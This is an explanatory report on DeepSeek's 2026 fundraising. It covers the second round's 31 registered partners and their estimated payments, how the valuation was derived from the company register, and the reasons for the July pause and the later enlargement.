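# Who invested in DeepSeek's second funding round, reopened in August 2026, and on what terms

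## DeepSeek and its first outside money, June 2026

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou. It develops large language models, the software behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. It took no money from outside investors for almost three years, then closed a first funding round of about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in June 2026. It opened a second round in July, suspended it, resumed it in August and registered it with the authorities in November. The second round raised roughly twice as much as the first.

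The largest investors in the second round were Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, and the battery maker CATL, at about 10 billion yuan each. Next came China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, and an arm of the brokerage CITIC Securities with about 8 billion each, then the venture capital firm Monolith with about 7.5 billion. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the second-round investors have no voting rights, and neither do nearly all the outside investors in the first round.

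DeepSeek has not published the sum or the terms. The company register shows what percentage each of the 31 new partners, three of them CATL funds, holds in the vehicle that holds their stake. The total of about 105.5 billion yuan and the amounts for Tencent and CATL come from press reports, which 刘 (2026) summarised for the business news outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The amounts for the other three are calculated by multiplying the total by their registered percentages.

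### A research lab on a hedge fund's profits

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, made his money in finance. He set up High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund (one that trades on the output of computer models), in 2015, and DeepSeek followed on 17 July 2023, according to 快科技's *DeepSeek获510亿融资 投资方公布* (2026). Sources disagree on how large High-Flyer grew. 快科技 puts its assets at more than 70 billion yuan at their peak, while 叶 (2026), in the National Business Daily article *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？*, says they passed 100 billion in 2021. Both figures are for assets under management rather than Liang's own fortune, and the profit from managing those assets paid for DeepSeek.

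Accounts also differ on where the money came from. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, says it came from High-Flyer's balance sheet, while The Information, an American technology news site, says it came from Liang's personal wealth. The difference mattered little for control of the company. Company filings in spring 2026 showed that Liang held 89.5% of DeepSeek through personal holdings and affiliated groups, according to *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China’s ‘Big Fund’ leads investment talks* on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site.

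DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model it said it had trained on a fraction of the computing power American rivals used. Offers of money followed, and Liang turned them down. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly seeks outside funding for the first time* reports refusals to leading Chinese venture capital firms and technology giants, and describes Liang as a long-standing champion of keeping the company free from commercial pressure. Venture funds bring that pressure because they have to return money to their own backers within some years, so they want products, revenue and a date for selling their shares. A lab funded by its founder's profits can do research and leave the rest for later. 叶 sums up DeepSeek's way of working as no fundraising, no commercialisation and no roadshows (tours to present a company to investors).

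Liang kept to that position even while raising money. At an online meeting in May 2026, he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make AI models more intelligent, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

### Why Liang changed course

On 17 April 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million from outside investors at a valuation of at least $10 billion. The money could pay for computing and better salaries, according to the summary in Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026).

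The sum was tiny for a computing budget. 叶 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big American technology companies would spend $805 billion on capital investment in 2026. The investment makes more sense as a way to set a price for DeepSeek's shares. AI researchers typically receive most of their pay in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares later at a price set now. If no outsider has ever bought into a company, nobody can say what its options are worth. According to the Financial Times article on FT中文网, Liang at first wanted only a nominal sum, enough to value the options and so stop competitors from luring researchers away with huge pay packages. Luo Fuli, who had helped develop DeepSeek's V3 model, had already left for Xiaomi, and Guo Daya for ByteDance, The Decoder reported.

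The Information gave a different reason in late June. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told it that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had released a preview in April and said the model was powerful enough to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. By their account, Liang saw how far ahead the leading models were and how much it would cost to catch up.

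The Mythos story doesn't quite fit the $300 million target that the same outlet had reported in April, which would be too little to catch up with Anthropic. It better explains why the target then grew more than twentyfold. The higher valuation probably helped too. One prospective investor told the Financial Times in early May that, with the valuation so much higher, Liang might raise more to build up funds for computing. Investors who spoke to 叶 also doubted that DeepSeek could keep up in the global race for long on its own money. These accounts all rely on unnamed people, and they are compatible. Liang may well have started with a small round to price the options, then expanded it once he saw both what competing at the frontier required and what investors would pay.

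### How a round sets a price and leaves a record

The figures in this story are easier to compare if you know the difference between pre-money and post-money valuations. Suppose a founder owns all of an invented company, Lantern, and agrees with an investor that it is worth 90 million yuan before the investment. That is the pre-money valuation. The investor then pays in 10 million yuan, so the post-money valuation is 100 million. The investor's stake is the payment divided by the post-money valuation, or 10%. If they had meant 90 million as the post-money valuation, the same payment would have bought 11.1%.

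Lantern must also record the deal. A Chinese company registers a nominal sum with the authorities, called its registered capital, and each owner's share of that sum shows what percentage of the company they hold. Suppose Lantern's registered capital was 900,000 yuan. To give the investor 10%, it registers another 100,000 yuan in the investor's name, for a total of 1 million. The remaining 9.9 million yuan of the payment goes into Lantern's reserves and does not appear as registered capital. Anyone who looks Lantern up can therefore work out the investor's exact stake, but not the price the investor paid.

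Now suppose that the 10 million comes from four investors, and the founder wants their money without giving them votes. The four pay into a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners supply money without managing. The founder's own firm is the general partner. The partnership owns 10% of Lantern, so each investor, with a quarter of the partnership, indirectly owns 2.5%, but the founder's firm votes the whole 10%.

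DeepSeek's second round is structured the same way. 刘 reports from the register that the company's registered capital rose from about 16.45 million yuan to 19.92 million in November 2026. About 3.44 million of the new total, or 17.265%, belongs to Hangzhou Chengyan, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Hangzhou Chengyan is the holding partnership, the limited partnership through which the second-round investors hold their stakes in DeepSeek. The registered capital does not show that investors paid in more than 100 billion yuan, so prices have to come from press reports and stock-exchange filings.

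### From $10 billion to 400 billion yuan in two months

After 17 April the reported valuation climbed quickly. On 22 April The Information, citing four people with knowledge of the talks, reported that Tencent and Alibaba were discussing an investment at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Alibaba soon called reports of its interest untrue. By 6 May the Financial Times was putting the valuation at about $45 billion and reporting that the state's main semiconductor fund, known as the "Big Fund", was seeking to lead the round. Two days later The Information reported that DeepSeek aimed to raise up to 50 billion yuan ($7.35 billion) and that Liang planned to be the largest investor. According to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly seeks over $7 billion in funding, setting Chinese AI record* (2026), DeepSeek also planned to release an updated model, V4.1, in June and to speed up its efforts to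 earn money.

The Information first named CATL on 22 May. In early June, Reuters' sources said the round would have fewer than ten investors and value DeepSeek at 350 to 400 billion yuan. Unlike earlier reports, this one specified that the valuation was post-money. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026) gives the details. The round closed in mid-June. On 15 June, US time, The Information put the valuation at more than $50 billion, and on 18 June a source told Jiang it was about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion) post-money.

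Some of these figures differ only because of exchange rates. TechNode converts the Reuters range of 350 to 400 billion yuan to $49–56 billion, while Dina, also citing Reuters, gives $52–59 billion. The April and May figures are harder to interpret because it is unclear from the published accounts whether they include the new money. The difference hardly matters for a raise of $300 million, but with a raise of 51 billion yuan, a post-money valuation of 400 billion yuan means a pre-money valuation of 349 billion.

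In November, 刘 put the first round's post-money valuation at about 330 billion yuan, well below the 400 billion that the press had reported in June. The new money would have bought 15.5% of DeepSeek at the lower valuation and 12.8% at the higher one. A later stock-exchange filing is better evidence on this point than any press figure.

Even the lower figure is nearly five times April's $10 billion. DeepSeek's business can hardly have changed that much in two months, but more people wanted to invest. One investor told 叶 that DeepSeek, given its good technology and reputation, had looked very cheap compared with listed Chinese model developers. The opening valuation was also a minimum, set by a company that had never before had to find out what investors would pay.

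### Who paid in June

The most complete list of first-round investors comes from 36Kr, a Chinese business news site, which obtained it from investment firms. 第一财经's *Deepseek首轮融资规模约75亿美元，创始人梁文锋为最大单一出资方* (2026) reproduces it. The approximate amounts below come from that list, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Investor | Payment (billion yuan) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 39.2% |
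| Tencent | 10 | 19.6% |
| CATL, with its affiliate Puquan Capital | 5 | 9.8% |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 | 5.9% |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | 5.9% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 5.9% |
| Monolith | 3 | 5.9% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 2.9% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 | 1.9% |
| Total | 50.98 | 100% |

Reuters' sources had given the same amounts for Liang, Tencent and CATL about two weeks earlier, which lends this account some support, though the two outlets may have been talking to the same people. 叶 asked Tencent, JD.com, NetEase, CATL and IDG Capital about the round on 16 June and got no answer. On 18 June the official register still showed no change in DeepSeek's owners.

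By the time the round closed, it had become hard to get into. One venture investor told 叶 that wanting to invest in DeepSeek did not mean Liang would take your money. An investor with Middle Eastern backing had been in contact with the company in April, but no Middle Eastern investor is on the list. A state-sector investor suggested to 叶 that Tencent, JD.com and NetEase, which did get in, hoped DeepSeek would fit their own AI strategies, whereas Alibaba already had its Qwen models. That explanation is weak for Tencent, which also trains its own models. CATL's interest is more concrete, since The Information reported that it was pushing hard to sell power equipment to AI data centres.

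The state's part was much smaller than the talk in May had suggested. The Big Fund did not lead the round and is not on the list. The national AI fund paid just under 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total, but got better terms than anyone else. It invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its votes, while the other outsiders joined a partnership managed by Liang, with no votes and a five-year lock-up during which they may not sell, according to the Reuters text in The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

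Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own, or 39% of the round. Jiang describes this as nearly half of the round and Dina as a controlling share, but Liang's control did not depend on it, since he already held almost nine-tenths of the company and managed the partnership that the others paid into. His money buys computers just as Tencent's does, but it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek was worth, because he was in effect on both sides of the deal.

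Only about 31 billion of the 51 billion yuan came from outside investors, who received a combined 7.7% of the company at a post-money valuation of 400 billion yuan. In the second round, Liang's firm has a share of just 0.0001% in the holding partnership, according to the register as reported by 智东西, so practically all of the 105.5 billion yuan came from outside. The total raised roughly doubled between the two rounds, while the money from outsiders grew to about 3.4 times its June level.

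## How the round was reopened, enlarged and priced

DeepSeek went back to investors about a month after closing its first round. Late on 14 July 2026, US time, The Information reported that it was raising a second round of 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) and working towards a Shanghai listing in 2027. Other outlets reported different figures that week. Reuters' sources put the round at up to 50 billion yuan and the valuation at about 500 billion, according to the Reuters text in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) gave a pre-money valuation of around $70 billion, or about 473 billion yuan. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding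 pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), published later that month.

These numbers are more consistent than they seem, because Bloomberg gave a minimum for the amount and Reuters a maximum, and the valuations are all within 6% of one another. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) describes a target that grew from at least 10 billion yuan to 50 billion, then 80 billion, and finally 100 billion. The jump from 10 to 50 billion probably never happened, since two outlets had already reported 50 billion in mid-July.

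One of Jiang's sources said that DeepSeek had limited the first round to a few selected backers and that the investors left out were still looking for a way to invest, which may explain why the company was raising money again so soon. Another source warned that the talks were at an early stage and that the valuation could change.

### The leak and the pause

Investors expected to sign in late July. But DeepSeek told some of them orally that there would be no signing in the coming days, Fan and Li reported on 25 July, citing people familiar with the matter. These people said the company might resume the deal later. It was unclear whether everyone in the talks had heard.

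Earlier that week, posts of a purported transcript of a meeting between Liang and unidentified participants had gone viral. According to Chinese media reports that Fan and Li cite, Liang talked about relying on Nvidia chips to develop AI and about China's persistent lag behind the United States. Neither point would have surprised investors much, but the remarks' circulation was awkward for a company that many in China regard as a national champion and that had just taken money from a state AI fund.

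Nobody has authenticated the transcript. Bloomberg said it had not verified the posts, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer its questions about them or the fundraising. DeepSeek also gave no official statement to the Korean outlet Newsway, although an insider told the outlet that the information was unreliable, according to 한 (2026), in *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단*. Less careful reports, such as *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026), treat the remarks as Liang's own.

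Some indirect evidence suggests that Liang said something of the kind. Fan and Li's sources attributed the pause "in part" to his frustration over online reports about his comments to investors during the first round. This suggests that the posts were based on real comments, but they may have misquoted him, which could have frustrated him just as much. The sources did not give any other reasons for the pause.

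### A restart and a missed deadline

The pause lasted less than two weeks. Between 4 and 6 August, Chinese media and then Bloomberg reported that the talks had resumed, with a target of 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) reported that the terms were not final but an agreement could come in late August.

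The one visible effect of the leak was that DeepSeek and its investors wanted to keep the deal low-key after the restart, according to the mainland media report summarised in The Standard's *DeepSeek resumes second funding round at pre money valuation of 500b yuan*. The talks included first-round investors and candidates that had missed out on that round. In the same week, DeepSeek still bought 140.8 million yuan of shares in the Shanghai listing of the robot maker Unitree, Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek made AI cheap. Now it is raising $8bn and buying robots*.

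There is little evidence that the price rose from 480 to 500 billion yuan during the pause. Bloomberg had given 480 billion as a minimum, and Reuters' sources had named 500 billion three weeks before the restart.

At the end of August, DeepSeek still expected to finish the deal that month, according to China Money Network (2026), which summarised the Wall Street Journal and the South China Morning Post. The post-money valuation was to be around $81 billion, the dollar equivalent of the 500 billion yuan plus the 50 billion of new money. Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding partnership, also dates from August, as 刘 found in the register, but it was still a shell with registered capital of 6,000 yuan. 智东西 shows that this did not change until the investors joined in November.

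The round did not close in August. On 24 September The Information reported a new deadline of the end of October, with the amount and valuation unchanged. The reason for the delay is unclear, but investors may still have been joining, since less than two weeks later the reported amount had risen by more than half.

### Why the same 50 billion yuan was $7.4 billion and "close to $8 billion"

English-language reports give two dollar figures for the round's target. The Information gave $7.4 billion in July. In August, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was seeking close to $8 billion, in the story that Dina summarises. The difference raises the question of whether the target grew by about half a billion dollars during the pause.

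The exchange rate cannot explain the difference. Converting 50 billion yuan to $7.4 billion implies a rate of 6.76 yuan to the dollar. Dina uses the same rate to convert the valuation of 500 billion yuan to $74 billion, and Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* uses almost the same one. The yuan strengthened a little in the autumn, when The Information converted 50 billion yuan to $7.5 billion, but the dollar would have had to fall to 6.25 yuan for 50 billion yuan to equal $8 billion.

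Rounding is the likelier explanation. Dina writes that DeepSeek wanted to raise about as much as in the first round, and 51 billion yuan comes to $7.5 billion, which rounds up to 8. The press had rounded just as loosely in June, but downward. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026) gives the amount as 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first sentence. The yuan figures are therefore better for comparison. Bloomberg's sources in August may have had a slightly larger sum in mind, perhaps 53 or 54 billion yuan, but every report that gave a yuan figure at the time put it at 50 billion.

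### From 50 to 105.5 billion yuan

On 6 October Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion). It said the total could approach 100 billion yuan based on signed term sheets, which are preliminary agreements that set out a deal's main terms (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL*, 2026).

The round ended on 22 October, within the new deadline. The Information reported that DeepSeek had completed the round with about $15 billion, which 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) converts to 100.2 billion yuan. Bloomberg reported a total of about 100 billion yuan the same day and, according to 虎嗅, a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan.

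Eight days later, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gave a more exact total, based on details of the round that the publication had obtained. The total was 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

Bloomberg attributed the doubling of the round to investors' interest, which pushed commitments above the target. But The Information reported that DeepSeek itself doubled the target midway, because it wanted protection against an AI bubble and because Nvidia's high-end chips kept getting more expensive.

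Both can be true, but demand alone is a poor explanation. Yicai Global reports that investors had wanted to put more than 100 billion yuan into the first round. DeepSeek took only about 31 billion from outsiders. So in June investors were already willing to put in roughly the amount DeepSeek accepted in October. The biggest change was in how much DeepSeek was willing to take, and The Information's version at least gives a reason for that.

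The deal reached the company register on 17 November, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026), and the press noticed it two days later.

### What investors had paid in June

The press never agreed on the price of the first round, which is needed to measure how far the price rose. The best evidence for it is from 16 July, when Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker listed on a Chinese stock exchange, disclosed that it had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith. The fund had 2.9 billion yuan and had acquired an indirect stake of 0.8265% in DeepSeek.

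Dividing 2.9 billion yuan by 0.8265% gives a post-money valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, or about $52 billion. (The "$67b" in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars.) Subtracting the 51 billion yuan of new money gives a pre-money valuation of almost exactly 300 billion yuan, the kind of round number people settle on in a negotiation.

A second company's disclosure supports a similar valuation. Jiuan Medical said a subsidiary had invested 750 million yuan through another fund for about 0.21% of DeepSeek. That implies a valuation of roughly 357 billion yuan, or between 349 and 366 billion allowing for rounding in the percentage.

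Press figures vary much more widely. The table's last column compares each one with the second round's pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan.

| Basis | First round, post-money (billion yuan) | Rise to 500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Press figure given by 刘 | about 330 | 52% |
| Korrun's stock-exchange filing | 350.88 | 42.5% |
| Jiuan Medical's stock-exchange filing | about 357 | 40% |
| A source of the South China Morning Post | about 400 | 25% |
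| People quoted by Reuters | 450 | 11% |

The comparison uses the post-money figure from June and the pre-money figure from the autumn. If DeepSeek issued no shares between the rounds, both figures cover the same shares, so the difference is a change in price. Comparing the two post-money figures, about 351 billion in June and 605.5 billion in the autumn, would give a rise of 73%, but much of that is cash the new investors paid in.

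So investors in the second round paid either 43% more per share than those in the first (rounding the first-round valuation to 350 billion yuan) or only 11% more. The filings strongly support the larger rise. At a first-round valuation of 450 billion yuan, a 0.8265% stake would have cost 3.7 billion, which is 800 million more than the Monolith fund had. At 400 billion, it would have cost 3.3 billion, also more than the fund had. Jiuan's 750 million would have bought 0.17% at the higher valuation or 0.19% at the lower one, not 0.21%.

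Fund fees cannot explain the valuations of 400 and 450 billion yuan either, because allowing for fees lowers the estimate. Korrun's 40 million yuan is 1.38% of 2.9 billion, and 1.38% of the fund's stake in DeepSeek gives the 0.0114% that Korrun disclosed as its own share. The 2.9 billion is therefore apparently the size of the whole fund. If the fund kept some of that for fees and expenses, less than 2.9 billion reached DeepSeek, and the true valuation was below 351 billion. If it kept 6%, the valuation was 330 billion, the figure that 刘 gave. That is possible, but there is no evidence that the fund kept that much.

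The high figures may come from counting the same 50 billion yuan more than once. Treating 350 billion as the pre-money valuation and adding the new money gives 400 billion, and treating 400 billion as the pre-money valuation gives 450 billion. This is a guess, though 虎嗅 does describe 350 billion as the pre-money valuation. It also adds a new employee stock option pool worth about 17.5 billion, for a total of 367.5 billion before the investors' money. Adding the investors' 51 billion would put the valuation after the first round at almost 420 billion, which does not fit the filings.

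The filings do not specify whether the funds bought new or existing shares, or whether their shares carried different rights, so Reuters called the result a valuation implied by a transaction, not the definitive price of the round. That caveat is fair, but the two disclosures are still much stronger evidence than any unnamed source, because they concern different funds and both companies had to answer to a stock exchange for what they published.

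### Working out the price from the November register

The register and a single press figure are enough to work out the second round's price, so no comparable filing is needed. The method is the same as in the Lantern example.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's registered capital before the round | 16.4475 million yuan | Register |
| DeepSeek's registered capital after the round | 19.9187 million yuan | Register |
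| Holding partnership's share of DeepSeek | 17.265% | Register |
| Tencent's share of the holding partnership | 9.5653% | Register |
| Tencent's payment | 10 billion yuan | Press |
| Tencent's indirect stake in DeepSeek | 1.651% | Calculation |
| Post-money valuation | 605.5 billion yuan | Calculation |
| Pre-money valuation | 500.0 billion yuan | Calculation |

Tencent owns 9.5653% of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, which gives it an indirect stake of 1.651%. If that stake cost 10 billion yuan, all of DeepSeek was worth 605.5 billion yuan after the round. At that valuation, the shares that existed before the round were worth 500.0 billion yuan, because they make up 16.4475 million of the 19.9187 million yuan of registered capital, or 82.57%.

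That matches the August valuation to within rounding error, so Tencent probably did pay the sum given.

Tencent's 10 billion yuan is still a press figure, but two checks support it. First, new shares make up the remaining 17.43% of DeepSeek, and 17.43% of the 605.5 billion yuan valuation is 105.5 billion. The Information reported exactly that total for the round, and the valuation had been calculated without it. Second, 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan for 7.174% of the partnership, which leads to the same valuation. Most of the payment figures probably reached the press from the same document, so they could share an error, but that error would have to inflate or shrink them all in the same proportion.

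According to the register, DeepSeek's registered capital grew by 3.4712 million yuan, but the partnership accounts for only 3.4390 million, so some 32,000 yuan must have gone to somebody else. At the price Tencent paid, about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, that share would have cost 0.98 billion yuan.

The buyer was probably the National AI Industry Investment Fund. It had invested about the same sum directly in DeepSeek in June, and The Information reported that it put in another 1 billion this time. Because the fund was already a shareholder, it would not have appeared as a new one, which would explain why reports on the register mention only the partnership. Press accounts of the register do not name the buyer, so this is an inference, but the sums match closely.

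The partnership's own registered capital is about 3.44 billion yuan, a thousand times its holding of DeepSeek's registered capital. 钛媒体 lists Tencent's contribution to the partnership as 329 million yuan. Both figures understate what investors paid, which was about 30 times the listed contributions.

### The extra 10 billion in the press

Most Chinese reports give a different valuation, 615.5 billion yuan. 金融界 used that figure in a headline on 30 October, and 郑 and 刘 repeated it after the registration. 刘 says it is post-money. None of these reports shows how it was calculated.

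A post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan does not fit the other figures. At that valuation, 105.5 billion yuan of new shares would make up 17.14% of DeepSeek, but the register shows 17.43%. To reach 17.43%, investors would have had to pay 107.3 billion in total, and Tencent 10.16 billion. Tencent's payment might conceivably have been rounded down by 160 million, but rounding cannot explain a 1.8 billion gap in a total given as 105.5 billion.

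The simplest explanation for the 10 billion yuan gap is a one-digit error that outlets copied from one another. Chinese reports count in units of 100 million yuan, so adding 5,000 and 1,055 should have given 6,055, but they printed 6,155. The pre-money valuation could also have been 510 billion yuan, but Bloomberg reported 500 billion when the round closed, and the register matches that figure.

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, cites a third figure from the database Crunchbase, $15.9 billion raised at a valuation of $90 billion. At the exchange rate The Information used for the total, the valuations of 605.5 billion and 615.5 billion yuan are $90.7 billion and $92.2 billion. Crunchbase's valuation is closer to the lower one, but it is too round to be strong evidence for it.

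### More shares at an unchanged price

DeepSeek had more willing buyers than it needed and could have charged them more. Instead, it roughly doubled the amount it raised and apparently left the price unchanged.

Enlarging the round diluted the existing shareholders, above all Liang. They would have kept 90.9% of the company had the round stopped at 50 billion yuan, but kept 82.6% after it reached 105.5 billion. Each new investor's money also bought a smaller percentage, with Tencent's 10 billion yuan buying 1.65% of DeepSeek instead of 1.82%. Tencent did not overpay as a result, because its shares cost the same either way and DeepSeek has an extra 55.5 billion yuan in the bank.

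In October, the last investors to sign paid the same price that Reuters' sources had quoted in mid-July, before the leak, the pause and two missed signing dates.

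## Who invested and how much

By the end of August, the press had named eight investors or groups of investors in the second round. China Money Network reported that three first-round backers, Monolith, CATL and the investment firm Shixiang, were taking part again. It listed five newcomers in talks: the private equity firms CPE and Legend Capital, the chip investor Stony Creek Capital, funds affiliated with the chipmaker GigaDevice, and state investment bodies from the city of Hefei.

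Seven of the eight investors on the August list appeared in November among the partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding partnership. The exception was the Hefei bodies, which do not appear there under their own names. Together the seven paid about 32.5 billion yuan, less than a third of the final total. The August list did not include Tencent, one of the two largest investors, or any of the state-controlled companies that together paid about 26 billion yuan.

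The state companies may have paid for the increase from 50 to 105.5 billion yuan, but no source gives the dates on which investors committed themselves, and talks can go unreported for weeks.

### The partners in the November register

杨 lists each partner's investment vehicle and percentage from the company register, and 智东西 reports the same figures. Every second-round payment in the table is an estimate, the partner's percentage multiplied by 104.5 billion yuan, which is the reported total of 105.5 billion minus the roughly 1 billion that went into DeepSeek outside the partnership. The last column gives the June payments from press reports.

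| Investor | Vehicle | Share of the holding partnership | Estimated payment (billion yuan) | In the first round? (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Shanghai Hengxiu | 9.57% | 10.0 | Yes (10) |
| CATL | Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan (4.92%), Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan (4.44%), Fujian Shidai Zeyuan (0.20%) | 9.57% | 10.0 | Yes (5) |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Investment Holdings | 7.65% | 8.0 | No |
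| CITIC Securities | CITIC Securities Investment | 7.65% | 8.0 | No |
| Monolith | Tianjin Lisi Xingshen | 7.17% | 7.5 | Yes (3) |
| China Life (insurance) | Qingdao Chengxin Zhida | 4.78% | 5.0 | No |
| CPE | Hangzhou Yuanfeng Panrui | 3.35% | 3.5 | No |
| Loyal Valley Capital | Ningbo Zhixing Yueheng | 3.35% | 3.5 | Yes (1.5) |
| Boyu Capital | Boyu Xiaohe | 3.35% | 3.5 | No |
| Shixiang | Shixiang Shangshi (Tianjin) | 3.35% | 3.5 | Yes (1.5) |
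| Stony Creek Capital | Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1 | about 3.35% | 3.5 | No |
| IDG Capital | Tianjin Yuncheng | 3.32% | 3.5 | Yes (3) |
| Meituan (food delivery) | Meituan Longzhu | 2.87% | 3.0 | No |
| China Telecom | China Telecom itself | 2.87% | 3.0 | No |
| vivo (phones) | Vivo Mobile Communication | 2.87% | 3.0 | No |
| Midea (home appliances) | Midea Investment | 2.87% | 3.0 | No |
| Gaorong Capital | Tianjin Gaorong Changying | 2.87% | 3.0 | No |
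| Legend Capital | Hangzhou Junlian Jiatu | 2.87% | 3.0 | No |
| Luxshare (electronics manufacturing) | Lizhen Precision (Kunshan) | 2.77% | 2.9 | No |
| NetEase | Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang | 2.39% | 2.5 | Yes (3) |
| CICC (investment bank) | CICC Hegang (Hebei) fund (1.43%), CICC Pucheng (0.48%) | 1.91% | 2.0 | No |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui | 1.60% | 1.7 | No |
| Trip.com (travel) | Shanghai Kehui | 1.43% | 1.5 | No |
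| GigaDevice | GigaDevice itself | 1.43% | 1.5 | No |
| Hengdian Capital | Hengdian Baihui | 1.43% | 1.5 | No |
| Hongzhuo Capital | Jiaxing Hongzhuo Keqing | 1.43% | 1.5 | No |
| Xiaohongshu (social media, known abroad as RedNote) | Xingyin Information Technology | 0.96% | 1.0 | No |
| Geely (cars) | Zhejiang Geely Chantou | 0.96% | 1.0 | No |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | None; probably invested directly in DeepSeek | None | 1.0 | Yes (0.98) |

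Excluding the AI fund, the table lists 28 investors using 31 vehicles, which is why The Information could report "nearly 30" investors in October while the register lists 31 partners. Press accounts say only that Stony Creek's share is more than 3.3%. The other partners' shares total 96.65%, which leaves 3.35% for Stony Creek.

The estimates are probably very close to what investors paid. CICC Pucheng has the second-smallest share, 0.4783%. China Life has 10 times as much, Monolith 15 times and Tencent 20 times, to within rounding. Nearly every investor's share is a whole multiple of 0.4783%, which would be expected if they had agreed to pay in steps of 500 million yuan. The exceptions are Luxshare, IDG Capital and the SMIC-linked fund.

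The percentages alone are not enough to establish that the step was 500 million yuan. But The Information had published payments for several investors on 30 October, almost three weeks before the press noticed the new register entry. According to 智东西, it reported 7.5 billion yuan for Monolith, 3.5 billion for Boyu and 6.5 billion for IDG Capital over both rounds. It also reported 1 to 3 billion each for vivo, Meituan, Geely, Midea, Luxshare, Trip.com and Xiaohongshu. The register fits all these figures, so whoever supplied them must have seen the actual allocation.

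金融界 describes the 10 billion yuan from CATL as a joint investment by the company and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun. The register does not show how they divided it among the three funds.

### Who came back

First-round investors had received preferential rights to take part in later rounds, according to the market research firm TrendForce, and a person close to the deal told 杨 that they could claim their allocations first. Seven of the nine outside investors from June's round joined the new partnership, and the national AI fund very probably invested alongside it. Together these eight paid about 41.5 billion yuan, or 39% of the round.

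Among the returning investors, Tencent again invested 10 billion, and CATL doubled its investment from 5 billion to 10 billion. Monolith, Shixiang and Loyal Valley Capital each invested more than twice as much as in June, while IDG Capital invested only slightly more. NetEase invested 2.5 billion, down from 3 billion. All of them paid the higher second-round price, so Tencent's second 10 billion bought a much smaller stake than its first.

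The two registers also allow an estimate of what the largest outside investors now own. After the first round, Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership for June's investors, held about 8.52% of DeepSeek (敖, 2026, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*). Tencent had just over a third of that partnership, and CATL and its affiliate Puquan Capital had about a sixth. Allowing for the dilution in November and assuming nobody has sold, Tencent indirectly owns about 4% of DeepSeek, CATL 2.8% and Monolith 1.9%. China Mobile, the joint-largest newcomer with CITIC Securities, has 1.3%.

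### SMIC, CXMT and Meituan

The October reports named three companies that are hard to find in the register. The easiest to identify is Meituan, whose investment arm, Meituan Longzhu, is a partner with 2.87%. Reports of an investment by Meituan or by a Meituan affiliate refer to the same 3 billion yuan.

One partner is Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui, a fund that paid about 1.7 billion yuan. 杨 connects it with 中芯聚源, an investment firm linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (东方财富网, 2026) also lists the investment firm rather than SMIC. SMIC itself is not a partner, and it is unclear how much of the fund's money, if any, came from it.

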